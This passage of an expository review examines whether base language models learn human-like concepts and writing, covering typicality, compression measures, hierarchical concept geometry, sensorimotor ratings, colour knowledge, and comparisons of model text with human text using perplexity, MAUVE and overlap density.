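
BERT is an encoder, a network that learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Base models are decoders, which use only the text that comes before. Because BERT did so well, Shani and colleagues suggest that understanding and generating language may need different designs. If they are right, training a network to predict the next token would itself make its concepts less like ours.

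Only some encoders match human typicality ratings better than decoders do, and only with their static vectors. BERT's static vectors beat those of the decoders, but RoBERTa-large, a similar encoder, does no better than most decoders. BERT also loses nearly all of its lead when the vectors come from the layer where it does best on categories. The encoders with the highest static scores, about 0.53 on Rosch's 48 items, come from CLIP, which is trained to match captions with pictures, so their scores do not show what a model can learn from text alone.

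Encoders do not consistently match people better when the measure is sentence probability, either. In Misra and colleagues' test with invented properties, the decoders matched people better than encoders of similar size.

Encoders' advantage in sorting words into categories has more support. Shani and colleagues compared four model families with similar training data, and T5, the only one with an encoder, again did better. However, T5 also differs from the others in other ways. Averaging a word's tokens may also put decoders at a disadvantage, because they process the first part of a word before seeing the rest. But Shani and colleagues found no link between their results and the number of tokens per word.

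### Measuring compression

Shani and colleagues' claim about efficiency rests on the idea that categories save effort but lose detail. Someone who knows only that an animal is a bird has less to remember than someone who knows the species, but can't tell a robin from a penguin. The researchers combine the two costs in one measure:

L = I(X;C) + β × average squared distance of items from the centre of their group

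The first term is the complexity of the grouping, which is the number of bits an item's group reveals about which item it is. With n items, it takes log₂ n bits to identify one. Once the group is known, it takes only log₂ s bits, where s is the size of the group. The complexity is the average difference:

I(X;C) = log₂ n − (1/n) × Σ s log₂ s

where the sum runs over the groups. Identifying one of eight items takes 3 bits. If there are two groups of four, 2 bits remain after the group is known, so the complexity is 1 bit. With groups of six and two, the remaining uncertainty is 2.58 bits for six of the items and 1 bit for the other two. That averages 2.19, so the complexity is 0.81. A single group of eight has a complexity of 0, and eight groups of one have a complexity of 3.

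Complexity depends only on the sizes of the groups. Two groups that each mix birds with tools have the same complexity, 1 bit, as a group of birds and a group of tools. The second term is therefore needed to distinguish good groupings from bad ones. It is low when the items in each group lie close together in the vector space. Its weight is β, which Shani and colleagues set to 1.

At every number of clusters tested, the k-means clusters had a lower L than the human categories. The paper concludes that models strike a more efficient balance than people, whose apparently wasteful categories may help with flexible reasoning.

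### Why the comparison favours the models

To calculate the second term for human categories, the researchers needed a vector for every item, which people do not supply. Neither the paper's main text nor its appendices state whose vectors they used. If they used the models' own, the comparison was nearly certain to favour the models, because k-means searches for the groups with the smallest squared distances in the space it works in. For the same number of groups, human categories cannot have a smaller spread than the best grouping k-means could find.

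An invented example with four birds and four fish shows the effect. In the model's space, reduced to a single line, three birds lie at 0, the fourth, a penguin, lies at 4, and all the fish lie at 5. In a space made from people's similarity judgments, the penguin lies at 1 and the other animals keep the same positions. People group the penguin with the birds, while k-means in the model's space groups it with the fish.

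| Grouping | Complexity | Spread in model's space | L in model's space | Spread in people's space | L in people's space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penguin with birds | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.50 | 0.09 | 1.09 |
| Penguin with fish | 0.95 | 0.10 | 1.05 | 1.60 | 2.55 |

Each grouping easily scores best in the space it came from. The model's lower score in its own space shows only that the model places the penguin differently than people do, which the AMI scores could already have shown.

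The complexity term is also a poor measure of how people think, because it depends on how many items the original researchers chose for each category. Misra and colleagues list between 50 and 60 items in each of Rosch's ten categories. Groups this similar in size have nearly the maximum complexity for ten groups, which is about 3.32 bits. K-means can make groups of unequal size, which have lower complexity. If Rosch had chosen 200 birds and 10 weapons, human categories would have looked more efficient.

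The scale of the vectors also affects comparisons between models. Doubling every number in a model's vectors quadruples the second term and leaves the first unchanged, though the items keep the same arrangement. The published formula does not correct for this, so a lower L for encoders may partly reflect shorter vectors.

Shani and colleagues found no relation between L and scores on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, in 13 instruction-tuned models (r = −0.20). They take this as a sign that efficient compression does not make a system more capable. With 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.4, so the result is very weak evidence either way.

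### Efficient categories in human language

Other research finds that human categories are close to the most efficient possible. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, studied the names that different languages give to colours. They imagined a speaker who has a colour in mind and chooses a word, from which a listener tries to work out the colour. A good vocabulary keeps the following quantity low:

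I(M;W) − β × I(W;U)

The first term is the vocabulary's complexity, the number of bits a word reveals about what the speaker has in mind. The second is its accuracy, the number of bits the word reveals about the actual colour. A language with more colour words can be more accurate, but its vocabulary is more complex. Zaslavsky and colleagues calculated the lowest possible complexity at each level of accuracy and found that real languages came close to it. Varying β alone accounted for much of the difference between languages. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) extended the finding to names for containers and animals.

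These studies measure accuracy in a space that reflects human perception. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023) represents the speaker's idea of a colour as a probability distribution over CIELAB, a standard colour space, centred on that colour. Human colour words are efficient for creatures that see as people do, but they would probably look inefficient in the vector space of a model that arranges colours differently, as the human grouping does in the penguin example.

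The two lines of research therefore don't conflict, although they seem to reach opposite conclusions about people. They use different formulas as well as different spaces, and the account of colour also has weak points. *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025) notes that it usually assumes a listener who draws ideal inferences and never mishears a word. To test whether models compress more than people, researchers would need to score both sets of categories in both spaces, with the vectors scaled alike. The claim that models compress more would have real support if their clusters came nearer than human categories to the best possible score in people's space.

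### How models arrange categories within categories

Human concepts also form hierarchies. A robin is a bird, a bird is an animal, and what is true of animals in general is usually true of robins. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) proposes that models represent such hierarchies with right angles.

Park and colleagues' theory concerns the last step of prediction, in which the model multiplies its vector for the text so far by the vector for each token in its vocabulary. A higher product means a more probable token. They look for a vector for "animal" that, when added to the text's vector, would make every animal word more probable without changing how probable birds are relative to mammals. They prove that if such vectors exist for "animal" and "bird", the difference between the two is at right angles to the vector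 for "animal".

For instance, let "animal" be (2, 0, 0), "bird" (2, 1, 0) and "mammal" (2, 0, 1). Subtracting "animal" from "bird" leaves (0, 1, 0), which is at right angles to "animal". The vectors for "bird" and "mammal" are similar, with a cosine of 0.8, because they share the first number, but they differ in the other two.

Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, both base models judging by their names. They took their categories from WordNet, a database in which linguists arranged English words in a hierarchy. For Gemma, they used 593 noun categories, each with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. They estimated each category's vector from 70 per cent of its words and found that the remaining words also scored close to the expected value, while random words scored near zero. They also found the predicted right angles. When they added the vector from plants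 to animals, the odds of an animal word over a plant word rose about 170-fold on average, while the average odds of a reptile over a mammal barely changed.

The last result is weaker than it sounds. Because the researchers changed the vector at the final step, the effect on the odds follows by arithmetic from the token vectors they had already measured. The odds for a particular pair of mammal and reptile words also shifted more than the averages suggest, typically by a factor of about three in one direction or the other.

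*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique, argues that the right angles are trivial because almost any two random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles. It reports the same pattern for sets of random words, and for joy and sadness, which one would expect to point in opposite directions.

Park and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. When they shuffled the vectors among the tokens, so that "robin" might receive the vector for "hammer", the right angles remained, because every bird word is also an animal word and the estimates for the two categories shared data. They then estimated each category from its own random 70 per cent of words. The right angles survived in the real data but disappeared in the shuffled data, where the cosines were around −0.2. The model's vectors do seem to reflect the hierarchy, but the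 evidence is the difference between the cosines of 0 in the real data and −0.2 in the shuffled data, rather than the right angles alone.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, explain where this structure could come from. They found that words closer together in WordNet occur near each other more often in text, and that the association shrinks by a roughly constant factor with each extra step. For a small hierarchy of organisms, the fitted strength of association at distance d is

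f(d) = 1.967 × e^(−1.235d)

which falls by a factor of about 3.4 per step. Take just four of the words, "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish". Flower and tree are two steps apart, through "plant", and flower and bird are four steps apart, through "organism". The contrast between plants and animals then accounts for f(0) + f(2) − 2f(4), or about 2.11 units of variation among the vectors. The contrast between bird and fish accounts for f(0) − f(2), or about 1.80. The broadest distinction is therefore the most prominent, and finer ones follow in order.

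Nava and Wyart found this order in many parts of WordNet, both in vectors computed directly from co-occurrence and in Gemma 2B's token vectors. In each case the match was much closer than with shuffled words. Vectors built from their formula alone also reproduced Park and colleagues' near-right angles. A base model can therefore end up with a hierarchy like ours without any special mechanism for hierarchies, which fits the view that text passes on human concepts. Their theory covers simple word vectors, not the training of a large model, and they left out words with several meanings.

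Both studies of hierarchy examine only the token vectors used in the final step. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that this excludes anything longer than one token, such as the fact that Babe Ruth was a baseball player, and looks for hierarchies in the model's intermediate layers. According to Nava and Wyart, the paper found that a simple linear calculation can predict the representation of a general concept from that of a more specific one.

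Neither theory includes typicality. In Park and colleagues' ideal case, every animal word has the same product with the "animal" vector, so a cat is as much an animal as a dog is. In Nava and Wyart's formula, closeness depends only on the number of steps, so two birds at the same level are equally close to "bird". Real vectors vary around these ideals, and Park and colleagues expect the variation to be small and random. Their estimation method would also tend to hide typicality, because it picks the direction along which members of a category differ least. If the remaining differences among bird words followed Rosch's ratings, with "robin" scoring higher than "penguin", the variation would not be random, and base models would match people within categories as well as between them.

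## Whether text is enough for concepts of sense and action

People learn much of what they know about robins and hammers by seeing, hearing and handling them, whereas a base model only reads about them. Grounded-cognition theorists hold that perception and action are part of a concept's meaning, so that thinking about a hammer partly re-enacts seeing and swinging one. *Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words* describes the most radical version of this theory, in which concepts depend entirely on such re-enactment and language plays a marginal role. The traditional opposing theory is that the mind converts experience into abstract symbols that are much like words.

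That theory does not imply that text is enough, because experience may still have to supply what the symbols mean. Text is enough only if people also write down most of what they sense, or enough for a reader to work out the rest.

Reading about an action activates areas of the brain that control movement, and reading about colour activates visual areas. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* describes an objection to using this as evidence that concepts are grounded in the senses and action, which is that the activity might be necessary for understanding, merely helpful, or a side effect. Trott, in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, calls the case against grounding a loose collection of observations, such as that people have many abstract concepts with no obvious link to the senses. *Symbols and grounding in large language models*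 suggests settling the matter by experiment. If concepts learned from text alone do not differ measurably from grounded ones, there is little reason to say that grounding matters.

### Ratings of 4,442 words

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of about 4,400 English words with those of four language models. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 also learned from images. All four date from 2023 and are far weaker than current models.

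The human ratings come from two sets of norms. The Glasgow norms cover qualities such as valence, which is how good or bad a thing seems, and imageability, which is how easy it is to picture. In the Lancaster norms, people rated from 0 to 5 how much they experience a thing through each of six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through actions of five body parts. The first prompts produced replies that the model had no body, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience each thing.

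GPT-3.5's ratings correlated with average human ratings at 0.90 for valence and 0.71 for concreteness. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, the team's 2023 preprint, reports much lower correlations for GPT-3.5 on sight (0.27) and movements of the feet and legs (0.38). GPT-4's correlations were 0.93 for both valence and concreteness, 0.76 for sight and 0.58 for the feet and legs.

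The researchers also measured how well each model agreed with individual people, and how well those people agreed with one another. The table gives the second average minus the first, divided by the typical spread of the correlations. If pairs of people correlated at 0.50 on average, a model correlated with them at 0.40 and the spread was 0.10, the figure would be 1. A negative figure means the model agreed with people better than they agreed with one another.

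| Dimension | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | −0.61 | −0.79 | −0.17 | −0.49 |
| Dominance | −0.53 | −0.59 | 0.08 | −0.18 |
| Arousal | −0.48 | −0.46 | −0.36 | −0.49 |
| Size | −0.30 | −0.61 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Gender | 0.27 | 0.01 | 1.15 | 0.90 |
| Concreteness | 0.20 | −0.75 | 1.97 | 0.08 |
| Imageability | 1.60 | −0.71 | 2.14 | 0.61 |
| Touch | 1.25 | −0.43 | 3.98 | 3.84 |
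| Hearing | 1.49 | 1.11 | 3.44 | 4.16 |
| Smell | 2.26 | 0.30 | 4.85 | 4.22 |
| Inside the body | 1.84 | 0.11 | 3.46 | 4.06 |
| Sight | 1.44 | −0.47 | 2.10 | 1.79 |
| Taste | 2.79 | 0.05 | 5.46 | 5.03 |
| Foot and leg | 1.11 | 0.18 | 2.28 | 2.16 |
| Hand and arm | 1.16 | −0.40 | 2.19 | 1.85 |
| Mouth and throat | 1.82 | 0.27 | 1.68 | 2.53 |
| Torso | 1.03 | 0.36 | 1.49 | 1.88 |
| Head | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 1.14 |

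The models showed no reliable shortfall in 16 of the 28 comparisons on the Glasgow dimensions, 4 of the 24 on the senses and 2 of the 20 on movement. Xu, Peng and colleagues conclude that the models match people best on non-sensory qualities, less well on the senses and least well on movement. They suggest that the match is weakest for movement because people write about it less often, or because concepts of movement depend more on having a body.

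The table supports the first step of that decline better than the second. On average, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Gemini all fell further short of people on the senses than on movement. The raw correlations for movement are low, but people may also agree less with each other about movement, such as how much they use their torso to experience a flower.

GPT-4 was the exception, agreeing with individual people on taste about as well as they agreed with one another. Gemini, which had also learned from images, still did nearly as badly as PaLM 2 on most of the senses.

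### "Flower" as an example

Ratings on separate dimensions don't show how a model relates one word to another, so the researchers also used RSA, taking each word's six sensory ratings as its vector. In this example, with invented ratings for two of the senses, the model makes only one mistake, which is to underrate the smell of flowers:

| Word | People: sight, smell | Distance from "flower" | Model: sight, smell | Distance from "flower" |
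|---|---|---|---|---|
| flower | 4, 4 | – | 4, 1 | – |
| perfume | 2, 5 | 2.2 | 2, 5 | 4.5 |
| painting | 5, 0 | 4.1 | 5, 0 | 1.4 |

People place "flower" closer to "perfume" than to "painting", but the reverse is true in the model. Wingfield and Connell (2022) found that such distances, when based on the Lancaster dimensions, explain variation in human similarity judgments that other measures don't.

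In the real data, the two GPT models' RSA correlations with people averaged about 0.41 for the non-sensory Glasgow dimensions, 0.39 for the senses and 0.19 for movement. The averages for Google's two models were about 0.31, 0.08 and 0.09. The GPT models matched people almost as well on the senses as on the non-sensory dimensions, while Google's matched them poorly on both the senses and movement.

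The preprint's plots for "flower" show the GPT models close to people on emotion and imagery but further away on the senses and movement. Xu, Peng and colleagues suggest that text can teach a model that flowers are pleasant, because people describe them that way. Text may be less able to convey how a flower's scent, texture and appearance go together.

### Problems with the ratings

Every non-sensory dimension in the study comes from the Glasgow norms, and every sensory or motor one comes from the Lancaster norms. The contrast between the two groups could therefore reflect how the researchers collected the ratings. The models rated the Glasgow words on one dimension at a time, but gave all six sensory ratings of a word together. According to the preprint, the instructions also listed the senses in one order and asked for the ratings in another. If a model answered in the order of the questions,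 its rating for taste would count as its rating for sight. This might explain some of GPT-3.5's low scores on the senses, but not its correlation of only 0.26 on imageability, a Glasgow dimension.

GPT-3.5's sensory ratings were also inconsistent. Agreement among its four sets of ratings was 0.93 for valence but only 0.28 for sight. If 0.28 is the agreement between single sets, random variation alone would limit the correlation between their average and human ratings to about 0.78. The actual correlation was 0.27, so most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation must have another cause.

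The models may have seen these ratings in training, since both sets of norms came out before the models did. The article's main text reports no test for this. GPT-3.5 did so badly on the Lancaster norms that it can hardly have memorised them, but GPT-4 might have. Memorisation could also widen the gap between the models' results on emotion and on the senses if valence ratings are more common online. The researchers did test the models on other published norms and mostly got similar results. GPT-4 reached 0.88 on people's ratings of how they grasp objects, so text can evidently teach a model some things about movement, unless GPT-4 had memorised those norms too.

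Average ratings also hide differences between people. An average of 2.5 for the smell of a flower could mean that everyone chose a number near 2.5, or that half the raters chose 0 and half chose 5. A model that reproduces the average will look unusually human in the table, because individuals agree better with an average than with one another. A negative figure therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4 understands valence better than people. The preprint notes that each model acts as a single participant and may not express the variety among people.

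GPT-4's largest improvements over GPT-3.5 were on dimensions that people's ratings link closely to sight, such as imageability. The strength of that link explained 70 per cent of the variation in improvement across the 18 dimensions, and 26 per cent of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM 2. But the models in each pair differ in much more than their training on images. Xu, Peng and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model that takes only text, performed about as well as GPT-4. *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) found that the sight ratings of GPT-4o mini, which does take images, correlated with people's at −0.08. Learning from images therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for rating sight well.

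### Colour learned from text

Colour is easier to test because scientists have measured how people perceive it. The colour space CIELAB gives each colour a lightness, a position between green and red and a position between blue and yellow, so that distances in it roughly match perceived differences. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) used RSA and probes to compare text-only models with this space. According to *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026), the models encoded aspects of the space's geometry, and other researchers have since found the same in other language models. Abdou and colleagues thought a complete match was unlikely because perception is only one of many influences on how people use colour words.

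A language model could learn how colors relate to one another fairly directly from text. People write "reddish orange" and "yellowish orange" but rarely "bluish orange", which is enough to place orange between red and yellow.

More recent results suggest that models learn which colours go together better than how far apart they are. *Color Me Correctly* (2025), a study of image generation, found that the vectors for the eleven basic colour terms formed groups by hue, but the distances between them correlated only weakly with distances in perceptual colour spaces. Eleven words make only 55 pairs, so those correlations are imprecise.

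Language affects how models arrange colours even when they also learn from images. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) found that these models arrange hues in a circle, but place the hues that English speakers call green unusually close together. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) proposes comparing how models arrange the same colours when they are described in different languages. If the arrangement changed with the language, vocabulary would be part of the cause.

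A model can capture how colours relate to each other without capturing what colour things are. For example, it can place orange between red and yellow but fail to give the right colour for a robin's breast.

### What blind people know about colour

People blind from birth learn about colour without seeing it, so they offer a test of what language can teach. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* reports that their conceptual knowledge strongly resembles that of sighted people, even for things people usually learn about by sight. According to *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*, blind and sighted adults give almost identical similarity judgments for words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse". Blind adults' brains respond differently to "rainbow" than to an abstract word such as "freedom", so they don't seem to treat visual words as simply abstract. Their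 brains also respond differently to "rainbow" than to "rain", which they can feel and hear.

*Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from an early age judged red to be heavier than yellow, as sighted people did, but less strongly. They may well have learned the association from language, with visual experience strengthening it in sighted people.

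This evidence counts against the most radical grounded theories, at least for sight. It is less useful for predicting what a base model can learn, because people's ability to make up for one missing sense doesn't show that text can replace all of them. Blind people can touch, hear, taste and move, and they can ask questions about what they can't see. Their other senses may give them some of the information that sighted people get from vision, such as an object's shape. Base models have none of these abilities, though they are trained on far more text than any person reads. Xu, Peng and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3's training text would take a person 20,000 years to read.

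### Attributes read from images and from text

Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025), in *Seeing What Tastes Good*, compared image and language models by their representations instead of their answers. They used 1,854 objects and 278 attributes, such as "is green", "has four legs" and "tastes sweet". For each attribute, they trained a linear probe on some of the objects and tested it on the rest. Each probe's score was based on how accurately and completely it picked out the objects with the attribute, minus the score expected by chance. They also trained probes to predict people's ratings of 155 objects on 65 attributes of experience, such as brightness and pain.

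| Model | Training data | Attribute score (higher is better) | Error on human ratings (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | images with captions | 50.1 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2B | text | 49.8 | 0.67 |
| Swin-V2 | images | 47.0 | 0.74 |
| DINOv2 | images | 44.5 | 0.80 |
| GloVe | text | 39.1 | 0.89 |
| Untrained SigLIP | none | 15.4 | 1.43 |

Gemma 2B appears to be a base model, so these results are more relevant to base models than the assistants' ratings are. Gemma did about as well as the best image model on the attributes and slightly better on the human ratings. GloVe, which builds one fixed vector per word from co-occurrence counts, did clearly worse. Gemma's score depended heavily on how the researchers extracted its vectors. It was 18.8 when they used the input vectors of isolated words and 49.8 when they averaged several later layers over ten sentences per word.

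Gemma and Swin-V2 scored similarly on "has four legs" (75.7 and 78.5) and "tastes sweet" (71.8 and 72.9). Gemma scored much higher on "is dangerous" (51.0 to 38.7).

The result for sweetness shows a weakness of the method, because Swin-V2 was trained on neither the taste of food nor text about it. A probe can succeed on "tastes sweet" largely by learning to recognise food. For most models, scores were higher when the objects with an attribute mostly belonged to one broad category (the correlation was about 0.54 for Gemma). The models also failed on some exceptions, such as kangaroos, which all four models with published examples classed as four-legged. Good scores may therefore partly reflect knowledge of categories, which base models clearly have.

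GPT-4o assigned attributes to the objects, and this may favour models that learn from text. But people supplied the ratings in the last column, where Gemma had the lowest error.

*Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) also found that simple regressions could recover much of people's sensory and motor ratings from purely linguistic representations, with better results for sight and hearing than for taste and smell. GPT-3.5's poor ratings of sight therefore don't necessarily mean that text contains little about it. Chlapanis and colleagues likewise found sensory features in Gemma 3 that tracked human ratings better than the model's own ratings did. Such results can show that the vector for "flower" contains information about scent, but not that a base model would mention scent when it writes about flowers.

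## How closely base-model text matches human text

Whether base models write like people is a separate question from whether they represent things as people do. Their training targets how they write more directly than how they represent things.

### Why training favours human-like text

Suppose that people continue a certain sentence with one of three words, with probabilities p of .7, .2 and .1, and that a model gives those words probabilities q. Training lowers the model's average surprisal on human text, also known as its cross-entropy or loss:

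loss = −Σ p log₂ q = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The first term, H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p, is the entropy of the human choices, which measures how unpredictable people are. The second, KL(p‖q) = Σ p log₂(p/q), is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits needed to encode those choices using the model's probabilities instead of the human ones. It is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. Training can't make people more predictable, so it can lower the loss only by bringing the model's probabilities closer to theirs.

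The table compares four possible models. Self-entropy is a model's average surprisal on text that it generates itself.

| Model | Probabilities | Self-entropy | Loss on human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | .70, .20, .10 | 1.16 bits | 1.16 bits |
| Sharpened | .90, .08, .02 | 0.54 bits | 1.40 bits |
| Flattened | .50, .30, .20 | 1.49 bits | 1.28 bits |
| Uniform | .33, .33, .33 | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |

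The matching model has the same loss on human text as on its own. The sharpened model overuses the most common word, so its loss is higher on human text than on its own. The flattened model underuses that word, so its loss is lower on human text. But equal losses don't guarantee a match, because the uniform model also has them and it doesn't reflect human preferences at all. A good model also needs a low loss on human text.

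Nobody knows the entropy of real human text, so if a model's loss is 3.7 bits per token, researchers can't tell how much of that comes from the text's unpredictability and how much from the model's error.

The divergence also penalises a model heavily for almost never producing a word that people often use, but very little for sometimes producing words nobody would use. A base model can therefore predict human text very well and still write strange things. For example, if a model follows the human probabilities 99 per cent of the time and otherwise picks a token that no person would write there, its loss is only 0.0145 bits per token above the minimum, but 63 per cent of its 100-token passages will contain at least one such token.

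Small errors also add up over a passage. The sharpened model's divergence is 0.24 bits. If it were that far off at every token, 100 tokens of human text would provide on average 24 bits of evidence that a person, not the model, wrote them, or odds of about 17 million to one. A model can therefore give very human-like probabilities for single words and still produce long texts that are easy to tell from human ones.

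### Base models in conversation

In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested how well base models imitate people in conversation. They describe a base model as a mixture of possible speakers. The conversation so far makes some speakers more likely than others, and the model's next reply reflects all those who remain plausible. They argue that post-training replaces this mixture with a single speaker, the assistant.

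They compared base models with their post-trained versions on five collections of English conversations. These were Reddit threads, two sets of chats between people and AI assistants (WildChat and LMSYS-Chat), and two sets in which people help each other with a task, such as booking a restaurant (MultiWOZ) or planning a trip (DialOp). Each model wrote eight versions of a person's next turn. The base models received only the transcript, while the post-trained models also received instructions to continue as the user.

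The researchers first compared the models' perplexity on human replies and on their own. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average number of bits per token, so a perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. On Reddit, Llama 3.1 8B had a perplexity of 13.2 on human replies and 19.3 on its own. After post-training, it had a perplexity of 23.2 on human replies and 6.9 on its own, which is the pattern of the sharpened model. In all six pairs with full results, the base model predicted human replies better than its post-trained version did on all five collections.

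Kang and colleagues describe the base models' perplexity on their own replies and on human replies as nearly equal, which overstates how close the figures are. On Reddit, perplexity was 1.2 to 1.6 times as high on the models' own replies as on human ones, and on WildChat it was up to 2.5 times as high. This matches the pattern of the flattened model, but an occasional token that no person would write could also produce it. The collections are public, so the models' training data may also include some of the human conversations, which would lower their perplexity on human replies.

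### Comparing whole collections of text

The second test used MAUVE, a measure of how similar two collections of texts are. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, and a clustering program divides the vectors into bins. This gives the share of human texts in each bin, P, and the share of model texts, Q. If people used a bin that the model never used, KL(P‖Q) would be infinite, so MAUVE compares both P and Q with a mixture of the two:

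R = λP + (1 − λ)Q

KL(P‖R) is high when the model rarely produces the kinds of text that people write, and KL(Q‖R) is high when it produces kinds of text that people rarely write. MAUVE converts each divergence into a number between 0 and 1, plots the pairs as λ varies, and takes the area under the curve. A score of 1 means that the two collections have the same proportion of text in each bin.

A test like this is stricter in one way than asking judges which of two replies a person wrote. A model that always wrote the most typical human reply could do very well with judges, but its replies as a collection would be far too uniform. Kang and colleagues mention an experiment in which judges mistook a GPT model for the human 70 per cent of the time. They point out that the judges could evidently tell the two apart but had swapped the labels.

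The first score in each cell is for the base model and the second for its post-trained version.

| Model | Reddit | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat | MultiWOZ | DialOp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | .97 / .69 | .86 / .78 | .82 / .76 | .62 / .35 | .46 / .39 |
| Mistral Small 24B | .97 / .90 | .97 / .62 | .95 / .70 | .67 / .67 | .59 / .49 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | .97 / .77 | .97 / .50 | .95 / .60 | .71 / .75 | .56 / .40 |
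| Qwen3 14B | .96 / .78 | .97 / .87 | .95 / .83 | .71 / .51 | .64 / .08 |

The paper's main claim, that base models score 0.95 to 0.97, is based on the larger models and the first three collections. The same models scored much lower on the two sets of task conversations, where a speaker has particular goals. Qwen2.5 even scored slightly higher on MultiWOZ after post-training. Kang and colleagues don't report a MAUVE score comparing one sample of human replies with another, so it is unclear what a perfect imitator would have scored on those sets.

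MAUVE also ignores the conversation each reply belongs to. A program that answered every message with a random human reply from a different conversation would score close to 1. High scores show that base models write the kinds of things people write, in about the right proportions, but not that their replies fit the conversation.

In the task conversations, base models were closer than post-trained models to people in when they expressed their wishes. In DialOp, the simulated traveller has a private list of wishes, such as outdoor seating. When the other speaker opened one conversation by asking how the traveller was, the person and the base model both replied that they were well and said thanks. The post-trained model immediately asked for places with outdoor seating. Across models, the post-trained versions expressed 2.8 to 6.6 wishes per turn, compared with 0.9 to 1.2 for base models and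 0.9 for people.

In MultiWOZ, the researchers labelled each turn by what it does, such as giving information, making a request or thanking someone. They compared how often each sequence of up to three labels occurred in human and model dialogues. Base models were usually closer to people than post-trained models, though not in the Qwen2.5 family. Two random halves of the human data matched each other more closely than any model matched the human data.

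### Where base models fail as speakers

Kang and colleagues say that base models sometimes write turns that don't belong in the conversation and, over long conversations, lose track of what the speaker wants or feels. In one WildChat example, a person asked a chatbot whether it was ChatGPT 4 and got an evasive answer. In the next turn, the person asked which version it was, while the base version of Mistral Small wrote "How can we make you the me?"

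To reduce such failures, the researchers had a base model propose several replies and a post-trained model choose one without changing it. On MultiWOZ, this raised the MAUVE score of Mistral Small from 0.67 to 0.87 but lowered that of Qwen3 14B from 0.71 to 0.40.

Kang and colleagues report that base models also have difficulty imitating someone with less knowledge, or solving a problem by a wrong method that a person might use. The models reproduce many typical human mistakes, but usually less often than people make them.

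### Overlap with existing human writing

In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had base and post-trained models continue the openings of five kinds of human text. They then searched for the continuations, phrase by phrase, in about 3.5 terabytes of text, nearly all of it from before 2023.

To calculate overlap density, their main measure, they find the longest run of words starting at each word that occurs somewhere in that collection, then average the lengths of the runs. If "the robin built its nest" occurs there, the lengths are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the density is 3. If only "the robin" and "built its nest" occur, the lengths are 2, 1, 3, 2 and 1, and the density is 1.8.

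| Kind of text | Human | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 12.2 | 8.8 | 6.3 |
| News articles | 11.7 | 7.8 | 5.3 |
| College essays | 10.7 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| Short stories | 10.3 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Opinion pieces | 6.1 | 5.1 | 4.8 |

The order is the same for every kind of text. However, the gap between people and base models exists partly because the collection includes the sources of several human texts, so some of those texts may match copies of themselves. For opinion pieces, which have the least direct coverage, base models reached 84 per cent of the human figure. The gap between base and post-trained models isn't affected, since neither kind of continuation could have been in the collection.

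Programs that detect AI writing also distinguished post-trained models from base models. Pangram, the most accurate detector in the study, flagged 98.5 per cent of post-trained continuations and 9.2 per cent of base-model ones. Part of the difference comes from the prompts, because the post-trained models received an instruction and the base models received only the opening of the text. When three pairs of models received the same plain opening, the post-trained versions were still flagged 31 to 90 percentage points more often.

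Base-model text can escape detection without being as good as human writing, or even making sense. Anand and colleagues had removed the most garbled base-model texts before this test. The detectors may also have learned mainly to recognise the style of assistants. Another language model compared base and post-trained continuations in pairs, and rated the post-trained one more relevant 97 per cent of the time and more fluent 94 per cent of the time. One of the researchers rated a small sample and also tended to favour the post-trained continuations.

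### Grammar and register

In linguistics, register is the way language varies with its situation, as between a news report and a chat with a friend. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave models the first 500 words of British texts from many genres and compared the models' continuations with the real ones. They scored each text on six dimensions that Douglas Biber derived from 67 features of grammar and vocabulary. For example, past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns tend to occur together, and both raise a text's score on the narrative dimension.

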